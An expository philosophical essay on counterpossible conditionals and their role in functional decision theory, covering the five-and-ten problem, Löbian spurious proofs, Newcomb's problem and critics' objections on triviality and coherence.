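# Counterpossible Conditionals and the Counterfactuals of a Deterministic Agent

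## Why a deterministic agent needs an impossible supposition

A counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if X were the case, Y would be the case". Most counterfactuals concern things that could easily have happened, such as "if Ann had struck the match, it would have lit". A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose "if" part could not have been true. Timothy Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* gives the example of what whales would do if they were fish. Whales are mammals by nature, so presumably no whale could have been a fish. Mathematics provides endlessly many more examples, because a false mathematical statement could not have been true. Counterpossibles also arise in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. An agent comparing its options asks what would happen if it took each one, though it will take only one. If the agent is a deterministic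 program, its questions about the other options rest on impossible suppositions.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, describes the five-and-ten problem. A program, A, must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and a second program, U, runs A and pays out whatever A picks. A takes no input and uses no random numbers, so its code alone determines its output, written A(). If the code yields 5, then "A() = 10" is false in the way that "7 × 8 = 54" is false, and no different course of history would have made it true. Yet the obvious way for A to choose is to compare what U would pay if A() were 5 with what U would pay if A() were 10, and one of those suppositions must be impossible.

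A cosmic ray could flip a bit in the computer running A and make it print 10, but that is the wrong event to suppose when asking what would happen if A printed 10. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. When it supposes that it goes right, it predicts its own insanity and all the bad consequences of it, so it keeps going left whatever lies to the right.

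Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a different argument against varying only the physical output. Two identical deterministic programs play a prisoner's dilemma: each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves its partner with 0. If one machine's output changes while the other's stays fixed, defecting looks better by 1 whatever the other does. But no run of the two programs can end with one cooperating and the other defecting. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the supposition should vary the algorithm's output everywhere the algorithm runs. Functional decision theory (FDT), the theory that an agent should choose the output of its decision function that would have the best results, rests on the same idea. An algorithm's output is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output again means supposing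 something impossible.

### Closest worlds and the vacuity thesis

The most popular account of counterfactuals among philosophers goes back to Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973). It ranks possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, by how similar, or close, they are to the actual world. "If X were the case, Y would be the case" is true when Y holds at all the closest worlds where X holds. In the closest worlds where Ann strikes her match, little else differs, so the match is dry, the room has oxygen, and the match lights. The worlds where she strikes it in a room without oxygen are more distant, and in the closest of those the match doesn't light. Both conditionals can therefore be true even though their consequents are opposite.

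Now suppose X is true at no possible world. In Lewis's version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), "if X were true, Y would be true" holds if some world where X and Y are both true is closer to the actual world than any world where X is true without Y. It also holds if X is true at no accessible world, meaning no world that counts as possible from the standpoint of the actual world. This second condition makes every counterpossible true, and the vacuity thesis is the view that this result is correct. If A returns 5, then on this view U would pay 10 if A() were 10, but U would also pay nothing and would also pay a million, so these conditionals can't help an agent choose what to return.

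Williamson, who defends the vacuity thesis, argues that the second clause follows from Lewis's framework and is not something Lewis could have settled the other way. Suppose that a sentence contributes to a counterfactual only the set of possible worlds where it is true, and that the only worlds that matter to what would hold if X were the case are the X-worlds. Then all impossible antecedents contribute the same empty set, so all counterpossibles must share one truth value. That value must be truth, because "If X were the case, X would be the case" should be true whatever X is. Williamson also argues that if X could not hold without Y, then Y would hold if X did. An impossible X could not hold at all, so it could not hold without Y, whatever Y is.

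Many people find the result hard to accept. Williamson borrows from Daniel Nolan the supposition that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, and asks whether sick children in the mountains of South America at the time would have cared. The immediate answer is that they would not have cared, and that it is false to say they would have. But squaring the circle is impossible, so the vacuity thesis makes both conditionals true. Williamson attributes the immediate answer to a fallible rule of thumb for judging conditionals.

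Nolan and others instead add impossible worlds, which are ways things could not be, where an impossible supposition counts as true. In one such world, Hobbes has squared the circle and the children do not care. Similarly, there can be a world where A() is 10 and U is 10 that is closer to ours than any world where A() is 10 and U is 0, so the agent's two conditionals differ in truth value, as they should.

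A theory that uses impossible worlds still has to rank them by closeness to the actual world. Possible worlds obey logic, so at a possible world where some program returns 10, everything that follows from its returning 10 also holds. At an impossible world, those consequences can fail. There is one where A() is 10 and U, with its code unchanged, pays 0, and another where A() is 10 and 7 × 8 is 54. Ranking such worlds requires deciding which departures from mathematics are small, and ordinary judgements about matches and rooms give little help.

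### The conditional of formal logic

The material conditional, the "if... then" of formal logic, might appeal to a programmer because it doesn't involve worlds and programs can search for proofs of it. But a material conditional X → Y is false only when X is true and Y is false. If A returns 5, then "A() = 10 → U() = u" is true for every number u, because the "if" part is false.

Soares and Fallenstein show how this can lead to bad advice. They describe an algorithm that takes a list of outcomes, best first. For each outcome, it searches the available options for one that provably leads to that outcome, and it recommends the first it finds. In their example, it advises a program with the options High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, whose entire code is the instruction to return Low. Because there is a proof that the program does not return Med, there is also a proof that if it returns Med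 the outcome is 3, so the algorithm may name Med as the best choice. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether such a program is an agent or more like a rock with the word "Low" written on it, and what it could mean to ask what would happen if it chose High.

By Löb's theorem, the trouble extends beyond programs with such transparent code. An agent that is still deliberating can derive nonsense about the ten-dollar bill even though it has not yet proved that "A() = 10" is false.

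### The five-and-ten problem

Here are the two programs in Demski and Garrabrant's version, with the agent choosing by proof:

```
U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5,  return 5

A():  search for a proof, for some x and y in {0, 5, 10}, of
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
      if one turns up with x > y, return 5
      otherwise, return 10
```

A refers to its own source code by quining, a standard programming trick. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Since one can code programs and proofs as numbers, PA can express claims about what a program returns and about what PA itself can prove.

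A takes the five if its search runs long enough. This is surprising because U is very simple, and there is an easy proof that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10. In that proof x is not greater than y, so one would expect A to default to taking the ten.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. As Wolfgang Schwarz's *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states it, if PA proves "if P is provable in PA, then P", then PA proves P. So PA proves that implication only for the sentences it already proves.

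Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, follows quickly from Löb's theorem. If PA proved that no contradiction is provable, it would also prove that if a contradiction is provable then it holds, and by Löb's theorem PA would then prove the contradiction. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove of any sentence that it has no proof, since an inconsistent theory proves everything and such a result would establish PA's consistency. This means the agent cannot rule out a misleading proof from within PA. Sam Eisenstat's consistency example, in which one action's payoff depends on whether PA is consistent, also uses the second incompleteness theorem.

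Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The derivation is as follows.

1. Suppose that P has a proof. A's search reaches it. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so x > y and A returns 5.
2. U runs A, gets 5 and pays 5. That makes the first half of P true.
3. A has not returned 10. The second half of P is a material conditional with a false "if" part, so it is true too.
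4. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 3 use only the code of the two programs and elementary logic, and PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves "if P is provable, then P".
5. By Löb's theorem PA proves P. A finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, meaning a valid proof that an untaken action leads to a bad result, where the implication holds only because the agent does not take the action. PA also proves the sensible implication, that if A() = 10 then U() = 10, directly from the code of U. The two implications are compatible, and together they entail that A() is not 10. Further reasoning does not help the agent, because its own choice makes its conclusion about the ten-dollar bill true.

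Step 1 assumes that the search is long enough to reach the proof, but a real search has a limit. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates. Roughly, suppose a theory proves that, for every k past some threshold, the kth sentence in a series is true if it has a proof of length at most k. Then for all large enough k, the kth sentence has such a proof. This effect can also be welcome. For example, two copies of a program might play a prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that the other cooperates. By Critch's theorem, both searches succeed and both copies cooperate, although it may look as if each must wait for the other forever.

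The example is somewhat rigged, as Demski and Garrabrant admit. The agent takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten by default, and only that asymmetry pushes it towards the five. An agent that tried short proofs first and acted on the first comparison it proved would take the ten here, but only because the easy proof is the shorter one.

Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* gives a reason to doubt that this will generally be so (UDT is updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT). In his example, action 1 pays 5 and any other action pays 10. The agent receives a proof from a separate proof-searching program, checks it, and acts on it if it is a valid proof that some action is best. Slepnev has the program search only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and every other action yields at most 5. If it finds such a proof, the agent takes action 1,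 which makes the statement true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid, and gets 5 instead of 10. Slepnev then adds a long, pointless computation to the branch that pays 10. A proof that another action is better has to work through that computation and so gets longer, while the spurious proof can ignore the branch and stays about the same length.

Some agents can avoid the issue by never comparing actions, as Fallenstein (2013) observes in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*. An agent that accepts any action that provably achieves a fixed goal needs only a proof that the action it takes leads to the goal, and for that action the "if" part is true. A maximizer, however, has to assign a value to actions it will not take. So does an agent that keeps to a fallback option unless it can prove that another is better. It can prove that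 taking the fallback yields 1, reject the fallback for that reason, and thereby make the implication "if I take the fallback, I get 1" vacuously true. Choosing usually involves at least this much comparison, so I think Fallenstein's exception covers few cases.

A better-designed search can avoid the five-and-ten failure. The algorithm that Soares and Fallenstein describe does so when it advises itself with no limit on the search. Suppose PA could prove that the agent will not take some option. Then PA could also prove that the option leads to the best outcome on the list, so the search would succeed in its first round. The agent would act on whichever implication it found there, making the "if" part true, and would get the best outcome. So either the agent does as well as it possibly could, or PA refutes none of its options and no vacuous proofs arise. The algorithm needs a halting oracle,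 an imaginary black box that can tell whether any given program ever stops. The safeguard also works only when the algorithm is reasoning about itself, so it doesn't help with the program that always returns Low.

An agent that is certain of its action cannot use ordinary conditional probability to evaluate the alternatives, because the probability of a payoff given an action of probability zero is 0/0. A little uncertainty avoids the division by zero but does not solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same spurious argument on the assumption that it does. Assigning probabilities to logical statements is a more serious proposal.

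### What the agent needs

The agent needs a nontrivial conditional, one that holds for some consequences of an untaken action and fails for others. The five-and-ten agent concluded that taking the ten dollars yields nothing, but the relation it relied on also holds between taking the ten dollars and getting ten dollars.

The answer must also give one definite payoff (or expected payoff) for each option. Ordinary counterfactuals are often less definite. W. V. Quine asked whether Caesar, in command in the Korean War, would have used the atom bomb or catapults. Either reply can sound right, depending on whether the conversation is about his ruthlessness or his weapons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* discusses another of Quine's examples, which supposes that the composers Bizet and Verdi were compatriots. Would Bizet have been Italian, or Verdi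 French? Lewis lets worlds tie for closeness and counts both conditionals as untrue. Stalnaker holds that one of them is true, though it may be indeterminate which. Either result is acceptable in conversation, but it leaves a program without definite payoffs to compare.

Finally, the agent has to be able to work out the answer before it acts, with the computing power it has. That excludes halting oracles. It also excludes any method that first calculates what the agent will do and then looks for the nearest world in which it does something else. Such a method is circular, because the agent calculates what it will do by comparing its options.

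## How functional decision theory uses the supposition

Defenders of functional decision theory accept that a deterministic agent has to reason from an impossible supposition, and they base their decision rule on it. The agent's decision procedure computes a fixed mathematical function, called its decision function. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) have the agent ask which output of that function would bring the best outcome, and they acknowledge that the question calls for counterpossibles.

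Yudkowsky and Soares also considered letting the agent suppose that it ran a different function, but concluded that this leads back to the same question. Kocurek, however, argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that something like it would work for most human agents.

### Two calculators

If two calculators of different designs, on opposite sides of the globe, both compute 6288 + 1048, someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too. She may still be wrong, because she may have misread the number or a cosmic ray may have struck a circuit. The calculators can agree without any signal passing between them because both are working out the same sum. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. If the function's output were different,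 both systems would behave differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two calculators don't need a common cause to give the same answer. Any two calculators on Earth owe their existence to many of the same historical events, but two calculators on different sides of the universe would also give the same answer, even if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently.

In functional decision theory, causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively. But if the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are not subjunctively dependent, because buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo.

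The examples of the scribe and the pink calculators involve ordinary counterfactuals, because the display and the purchase could have been different. The agreement between the two calculators involves a counterpossible, because the test is what they would display if 6288 + 1048 had a different sum. Applying subjunctive dependence to a mathematical function therefore already relies on a judgement about a counterpossible, so the notion can't explain what makes a counterpossible true.

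An accurate predictor has a model of the agent's decision function. If the model is good, her prediction matches the agent's action for the same reason that two working calculators show the same answer to the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say that imagining the action changing while the prediction stays fixed is like imagining a working calculator that displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 when the sum is still 7336.

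### The formulas

FDT has two established rivals, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). All of them tell an agent to maximise expected value, and they differ over what the agent should suppose when it evaluates an action. In Yudkowsky and Soares's notation, slightly adapted, the formulas are:

```
EDT(P, x)     =  the a that maximises  E( V | OBS = x, ACT = a )
CDT(P, G, x)  =  the a that maximises  E( V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x )
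FDT(P, G, x)  =  the a that maximises  E( V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a) )
```

Here a ranges over the available actions, and x is what the agent has observed. OBS and ACT are the variables for its observation and action. P is its probability distribution over the ways things might be. V is the value of the outcome, and E is the expectation of V, its average over possible outcomes weighted by probability. The expression to the right of the bar determines which probabilities the average uses.

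An EDT agent uses ordinary conditional probabilities. It averages the value of the outcomes in the cases where it has observed x and taken a. This average reflects every correlation between its action and the rest of the world, including those that no mechanism sustains.

A CDT agent also needs a graph, G, whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to effects. The operator do comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. To apply do(ACT = a), the agent sets ACT to a, recalculates every variable downstream of ACT, and leaves the others as they were. So when the agent supposes that it acts differently, its own past and other people's earlier predictions stay the same.

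FDT applies the same operator to a different node, the output of the agent's own decision function. Its graph has nodes for mathematical facts as well as physical events. One node might represent the value of 6288 + 1048, for example, and the agent should put most of its probability on 7336. The quotation marks in the formula (Yudkowsky and Soares use underlining) mark the name of the decision function's output node. FDT(P, G, x) on the left is the action the calculation produces, and "FDT(P, G, x)" on the right is a variable in the agent's model that stands for that action. The agent can manipulate the variable without knowing its value, and quining makes the self-reference harmless.

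Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, condense the difference from CDT into a slogan: "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." They also write the expected value as a sum over states of the world. Kocurek gives a simplified version of that sum, which makes the impossible supposition easier to see:

```
EDT:  sum over states s of   P(s | a) × V(a, s)
CDT:  sum over states s of   P(s || a) × V(a, s)
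FDT:  sum over states s of   P(s || δ is highest at a) × V(a, s)
```

The double bar marks a supposition probability, the probability of a state supposing that something were the case. For simplicity, Kocurek identifies P(s || a) with the probability that s would be the case if the agent did a. The agent's decision function, δ, takes a decision problem and an option and returns a number, and the agent picks the option with the highest number. It is a mathematical fact which option that is. If δ is highest at one option, then "δ is highest at a" is impossible for every other a, but the formula still requires a probability for each state on that supposition. Kocurek's version has no graph, so the counterpossibles appear explicitly in the formula. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the arrows out of the node for the decision function fill the role of these counterpossibles.

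### Newcomb's problem in numbers

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box, A, with $1,000 in it, and an opaque box, B. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and has left B empty otherwise.

The EDT agent reasons that if it takes only B, the chance that B is full is 0.99, so its expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it takes both boxes, that chance is 0.01, so its expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. It therefore takes only B.

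The CDT agent's graph has no arrow from the action to the prediction, so the chance that B is full is the same number p whichever action the agent supposes, and taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. The predictor can follow this argument, so the CDT agent usually finds B empty and leaves with $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares call their FDT agent Fiona. Her graph has arrows from her decision function to both her action and the prediction. When she sets the decision function's node to "one box", the prediction changes along with the action, and B is full with probability 0.99. When she sets it to "two boxes", the probability is 0.01. Her expected payoffs match the EDT agent's, and she takes one box.

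| Model | Chance B is full, one box | Chance B is full, two boxes | Value of one box | Value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | p | p | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| FDT, with an arrow to the prediction | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| FDT, without that arrow | p | p | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

The last two rows use the same formula, which multiplies, adds and picks the larger total. The sums of money and the 99% come from the description of the problem. Whether the chance of a full box should change when Fiona supposes a different output depends on the arrow, which the modeller drew. With the arrow in place, the predictor's exact accuracy hardly matters, because taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

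The modeller can't decide from the predictor's record alone whether to draw the arrow from the agent's decision function to the prediction. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, that the agent has blue eyes, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. This predictor is also right about 99% of blue-eyed people, but her prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision function, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. The modeller has to know how the predictor makes her prediction and judge from that whether it would have been different if the function's output had been different.

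The smoking lesion dilemma shows the same thing. In this imaginary case smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer 99% of the time, while people without it get cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping death by cancer is worth $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares obtain the EDT and CDT models of this case by relabelling their models of Newcomb's problem, with "two boxes" becoming "smoke" and "empty" becoming "dead". The EDT agent refrains and the CDT agent smokes, by the same arithmetic as before. Fiona's graph can't be relabelled this way, because cancer doesn't depend on what her decision function outputs. With a new graph that omits this dependence, she smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares think the dilemma is badly confused, since the agent must be ignorant of its own desires, but the comparison still shows how much FDT's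 verdict depends on the graph.

Fiona and the EDT agent get the same totals in Newcomb's problem, but they calculate them differently. Once Fiona has worked through the argument, she is almost certain that she will take one box, and so about 99% sure that B is full. She still takes only one box, because to evaluate taking both, she supposes that her function outputs "two boxes", and on that supposition the probability that B is full is 0.01. An EDT agent that was completely certain of taking one box would have no figure for taking two, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

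The observation x also enters FDT's formula differently. Suppose box B is transparent too, and the predictor filled it if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. Fiona sees $1,000,000 in B. A CDT agent would hold that fixed and take both boxes for $1,001,000. Fiona uses the observation only to select which output to vary, namely her function's output on the input "full". If that output were "two boxes", the predictor would probably have left B empty. Assuming Fiona would take both boxes on seeing B empty, her expected payoff is $990,010 for the output "one box" and $11,000 for "two boxes". So she leaves $1,000 that she can see, even though the supposition behind that choice probably conflicts with her seeing B full. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, and MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, reject the theory partly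 because of versions of this case.

### What FDT's authors concede

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning FDT's "main drawback" relative to CDT. They say FDT needs an operator that takes any logical sentence and updates P to represent that sentence being true. An agent could then work out, for example, how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture, another open problem about prime numbers, were false. They don't know how to define this operator, so they instead give the agent's calculation a graph as an input.

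This gives the graph the same formal status as the one in CDT. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done this for the arrows that leave a mathematical node, and Yudkowsky and Soares aren't sure that Pearl's framework can accommodate them. They describe working out how to infer these arrows as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

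Levinstein and Soares accept the worry that functional decision theory (FDT) needs conditionals with logically impossible antecedents: "This worry is correct." In the workshop version, Soares and Levinstein (2017) specify that the question concerns one particular function, which rules out the reading on which the agent merely might have run another. In both versions they say that FDT needs a more developed theory of such conditionals to succeed, unless someone finds another way to formulate it.

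They also need an account of when two algorithms are similar. A predictor who runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent computes a different function, so the account of the two calculators doesn't cover her. Newcomb's predictor, who errs 1% of the time, may well be running such an approximation. The calculation above uses a separate random variable to make the prediction accurate 99% of the time. This gives the right number but doesn't explain why the prediction should still be linked to Fiona's decision when the predictor's function differs from hers.

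Soares and Fallenstein find the same gap in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs from their game between identical programs, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, provided that the graph links the opponent's action to the agent's algorithm. They point out that a program would have to discover this link on its own from a detailed description of the world, which might not mention algorithms at all. The opponent's code might be disguised or written in another programming language. Even a reliable test for exact copies would miss an opponent that only tends to act like the agent.

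Soares and Fallenstein also ask which laws of logic a deterministic algorithm would break if it gave a different output, and what would then happen to other algorithms and other logical statements. They doubt whether these questions have meaning, and whether any satisfactory method of reasoning about such cases exists. They suggest that if none does, programmers might have a system work out which decision theory humans would have wanted given more time. The programmers would still have to trust how the system made decisions while it did so.

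### The case for calling the difficulty technical

Despite these admissions, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about the twin prime conjecture being false, although either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a mathematician who doesn't know whether the conjecture holds is considering something that may be true, whereas Fiona supposes an output that she is almost sure her function doesn't have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both worked, also treats reasoning under logical uncertainty and defining counterlogical reasoning as distinct problems in *New paper* (2017). Their remark that they expect elliptic curves to have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false is a better comparison. Mathematicians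 have proved the theorem, so supposing it false is like Fiona's supposition, and it seems to have some consequences and not others.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an agent needs only a narrow class of counterpossibles. It has to judge how a predictor's prediction would change if the FDT algorithm had a different output, but not what would follow if 7 were even. This removes many of the hardest cases. But the five-and-ten problem belongs to the narrow class, since the agent needs to know only what U() would return if A() were 10, and the proof search got that wrong. A modeller who reads U's code can draw an arrow from A() to U() and immediately get the right answer. These judgments are easy for someone who already understands how the environment uses the agent's output, and the open problem is how a program could reach that understanding.

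People seem able to reason this way. They can often tell when someone is predicting them and think about what their choices imply for the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that reasonable heuristics exist, even if nobody has written them down. People's ability is good evidence that the reasoning is possible in familiar cases, but it gives a programmer little to implement. People also disagree about the cases that matter most here, since defenders of two-boxing hold the contents of the box fixed.

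Another reply is that CDT requires similar suppositions. A deterministic agent that follows CDT will take only one action, but it also imagines taking the others. When it faces a perfect predictor, it even imagines the predictor getting it wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any principled objection to the idea that FDT agents control their decision function applies equally to the idea that CDT agents control their actions. This is a fair point about control. But a machine could act differently in a possible world with a slightly different past or a stray cosmic ray. The CDT agent's supposition therefore holds at some possible world, and the standard ranking of worlds applies to it, whereas Fiona's supposition holds at no possible world.

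Levinstein and Soares can reply that Fiona doesn't need a world where her supposition is true. They treat a hypothetical as a tool that an agent builds from its beliefs, like notes on scratch paper, and they remain agnostic about the metaphysical status of mathematical objects. An agent passes their test if, when it imagines a different output, it changes all and only the things that subjunctively depend on that output. They think these dependencies are clear in the problems they discuss, where if one copy of a function were to output something else, every other copy would too. In an unfamiliar environment, the agent would have to identify the dependencies by itself, and it would get a definite answer even if its graph of them were wrong.

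## Objections: triviality, incoherence and what to hold fixed

FDT's formula requires probabilities on the supposition that the agent's decision function had an output it doesn't have. Without them, we can't calculate what the corresponding option is worth. Critics conclude that the formula has no content until its defenders explain the supposition. Schwarz made this objection in a referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, and later published parts of the report. The philosopher William MacAskill made it again the following year in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Both also think that some of FDT's advice is plainly wrong, such as its advice to take a box that the agent knows contains a bomb. This is a separate objection because it assumes that FDT gives definite advice.

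Schwarz first asks what the agent is supposing. If box B is empty, the natural answer to what the agent would get by taking only B is "nothing", yet Yudkowsky and Soares often write as though the agent would find $1,000,000. Schwarz grants that, with a very reliable predictor, the question can also be read so that the prediction would have been different too, but he thinks the ordinary reading remains. He advises Yudkowsky and Soares to drop all claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and to define an option's value by what would happen if FDT's output were that option. That definition is clear, but it depends entirely on a mathematically impossible supposition. Schwarz wonders why they don't use a contingent one, such as that the agent is the kind of agent who takes one box.

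### When everything follows

Mathematicians suppose impossible things whenever they refute a claim by deriving a contradiction from it. Schwarz's example is the proof that there is no largest prime. If there were one, someone could multiply all the primes together and add 1. The result would be prime, yet larger than every prime. In such arguments, mathematicians accept "if A were the case, B would be the case" whenever B follows from A, even if B is a contradiction. Schwarz says FDT is doomed if it supposes things this way, because everything follows from a mathematical falsehood.

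A short proof shows this for Newcomb's problem. Let 1 stand for taking one box and 2 for taking both, and say that Fiona's function returns 1, which anyone can prove by running it. Now suppose that it returned 2. Then 1 would equal 2. Subtracting 1 from each side gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by a million gives 0 = 1,000,000. So if her function returned 2, box B would be empty and would also contain $1,000,000, and in Schwarz's version a round square as well.

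The argument shows only that one way of supposing is useless to an agent. Someone who wants to refute a supposition may use every established fact against it, and the derivation above depends on the fact that the function returns 1. FDT's graph leaves that fact out. Fiona replaces the value at her function's node with "two boxes", so she never has both values and never derives 1 = 2.

But a function's output is the last step of a long calculation. If Fiona keeps all the earlier steps and the rules of arithmetic that connect them, she can derive again that the answer is 1. To suppose a different answer, she has to drop at least one step. A graph with a single node for the whole function doesn't show which one, and in some problems the choice matters.

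### Is it still a probability?

Schwarz's worry about coherence concerns what Fiona still believes when she supposes D, the sentence "the function outputs two boxes". She presumably remains certain of elementary mathematics, including the axioms of Peano arithmetic. Schwarz remarks that if she were no longer sure whether 0 = 1, all bets would be off. But the axioms entail that her function outputs "one box", and so entail "not D". Supposing D gives D a probability of 1. The axioms also have probability 1, and anything they entail must be at least as probable, so "not D" has probability 1 too. The probabilities of D and "not D" then add up to 2, when they should add up to 1.

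Numbers like these would wreck a decision, because an agent using them would always prefer the option it is not going to take. If it gives probability 1 to everything that follows from an impossible supposition, it will give probability 1 to both "B is full" and "B is empty". If it is going to take one box, that option is worth $990,000, as before, but taking both is worth $1,001,000 + $1,000 = $1,002,000. If it is going to take both boxes, that option is worth $11,000, but taking one is worth $1,000,000 + $0 = $1,000,000.

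Incoherence also threatens an argument that Yudkowsky and Soares base on a theorem in James Joyce's 1999 book on causal decision theory. Joyce's representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected value. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the theorem covers FDT, because it leaves open how an agent should think about what would result from its actions, and FDT differs from CDT only on that point. Schwarz replies that the theorem assumes that supposing something turns one coherent probability function into another.

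Schwarz finds a further mismatch in blackmail cases. An FDT agent may refuse to pay because a blackmailer who foresaw the refusal would probably have left it alone. But on the supposition that its function outputs "refuse", the agent probably never gets a demand to refuse. FDT thus evaluates an action using situations in which the agent doesn't perform it. He says the incoherence and the missing action contradict the first two points in the statement of Joyce's theorem. He doesn't think a decision theory needs a representation theorem, so FDT could do without one, but its defenders would lose a general argument for their formula.

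Kocurek has a reply on coherence. He considers an agent that supposes "A and not A". On that supposition the whole sentence has probability 1, so A has probability 1 and so does "not A", which breaks the rule that the probability of "not A" is 1 minus the probability of A. Kocurek says that the trouble comes from running together two meanings of "not". One is the operation the agent uses in its own thinking, which he writes ¬. The other is the operation that the theorist uses when stating the rules of probability, which he writes −. If P* is the agent's probability function after it has made the supposition, then:

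```
P*( A )    =  1
P*( ¬A )   =  1     ¬ as the agent understands it
P*( −A )   =  0     − as the theorist understands it
```

By definition, −A holds exactly where A fails, so the probabilities of A and −A always add up to 1. The probabilities of A and the agent's ¬A need not, because an agent that supposes a contradiction is supposing that A and ¬A hold together. Kocurek compares this to an intuitionistic logician, who doesn't accept "A or ¬A" as a general law. She may give it a probability below 1, but a theorist can still describe her beliefs with an ordinary probability function that gives "A or −A" probability 1.

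Fiona can now be certain of the axioms and of D at once. The entailment from the axioms to "not D" holds in her mathematics, and the theorist's function doesn't have to respect it. This answers the charge that her suppositions can't have probabilities at all. (Logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to logical statements without being certain of everything the axioms entail, suggest a different answer.)

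Coherence alone rules out very little, though. A coherent function can give "B is full" a probability of 0.01 or 0.99 on the supposition of D. With 0.99, taking both boxes is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, which beats the $990,000 for one box. So Fiona needs a reason to use 0.01. Kocurek proposes that she consider other ways of interpreting the terms in her supposition, but he concedes that there are vastly many possible interpretations, that only a few are reasonable, and that context determines which. In that sense, he says, the problem lingers. His reply also doesn't address the blackmail mismatch, which has nothing to do with the meaning of "not".

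### How far the change spreads

Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event at a particular time went differently. But a function's output has no time or place, and Schwarz knows of no good model for supposing such general propositions, even possible ones. He considers a case in which FDT outputs B for a problem P and B′ for a different problem P′, and asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT outputs A for P may hold fixed that it outputs B′ for P′. If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

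Suppose Alice and Bob both follow FDT and each cares only about their own money. Alice can take $10 or $5. In another city, Bob can keep $100 or give it to Alice, and he keeps it. Alice asks what would happen if her function output "$5". The function compares two numbers and returns the option with the larger one, so it could output "$5" only if it got the comparison wrong.

If the comparison comes out wrong only for Alice's problem, Bob still keeps his money, her options are worth $5 and $10, and she takes the $10. But perhaps the comparison would always return the option with the smaller number. Bob would then compare 100 with 0 and give Alice his $100, so she values her $5 option at $105 and takes it. In fact Bob keeps his money, and Alice ends up with $5 when she could have had $10. If she gives probability q to the comparison always being reversed, she values the $5 option at 5 + 100q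 dollars and wrongly takes it when q exceeds 0.05.

Yudkowsky and Soares's notation suggests that Bob's choice stays fixed when Alice's output varies, if no arrow connects their nodes. The node Alice varies is labelled with her function and its inputs, which are her model of the world and her observations. Bob's inputs are different, so his output has its own node.

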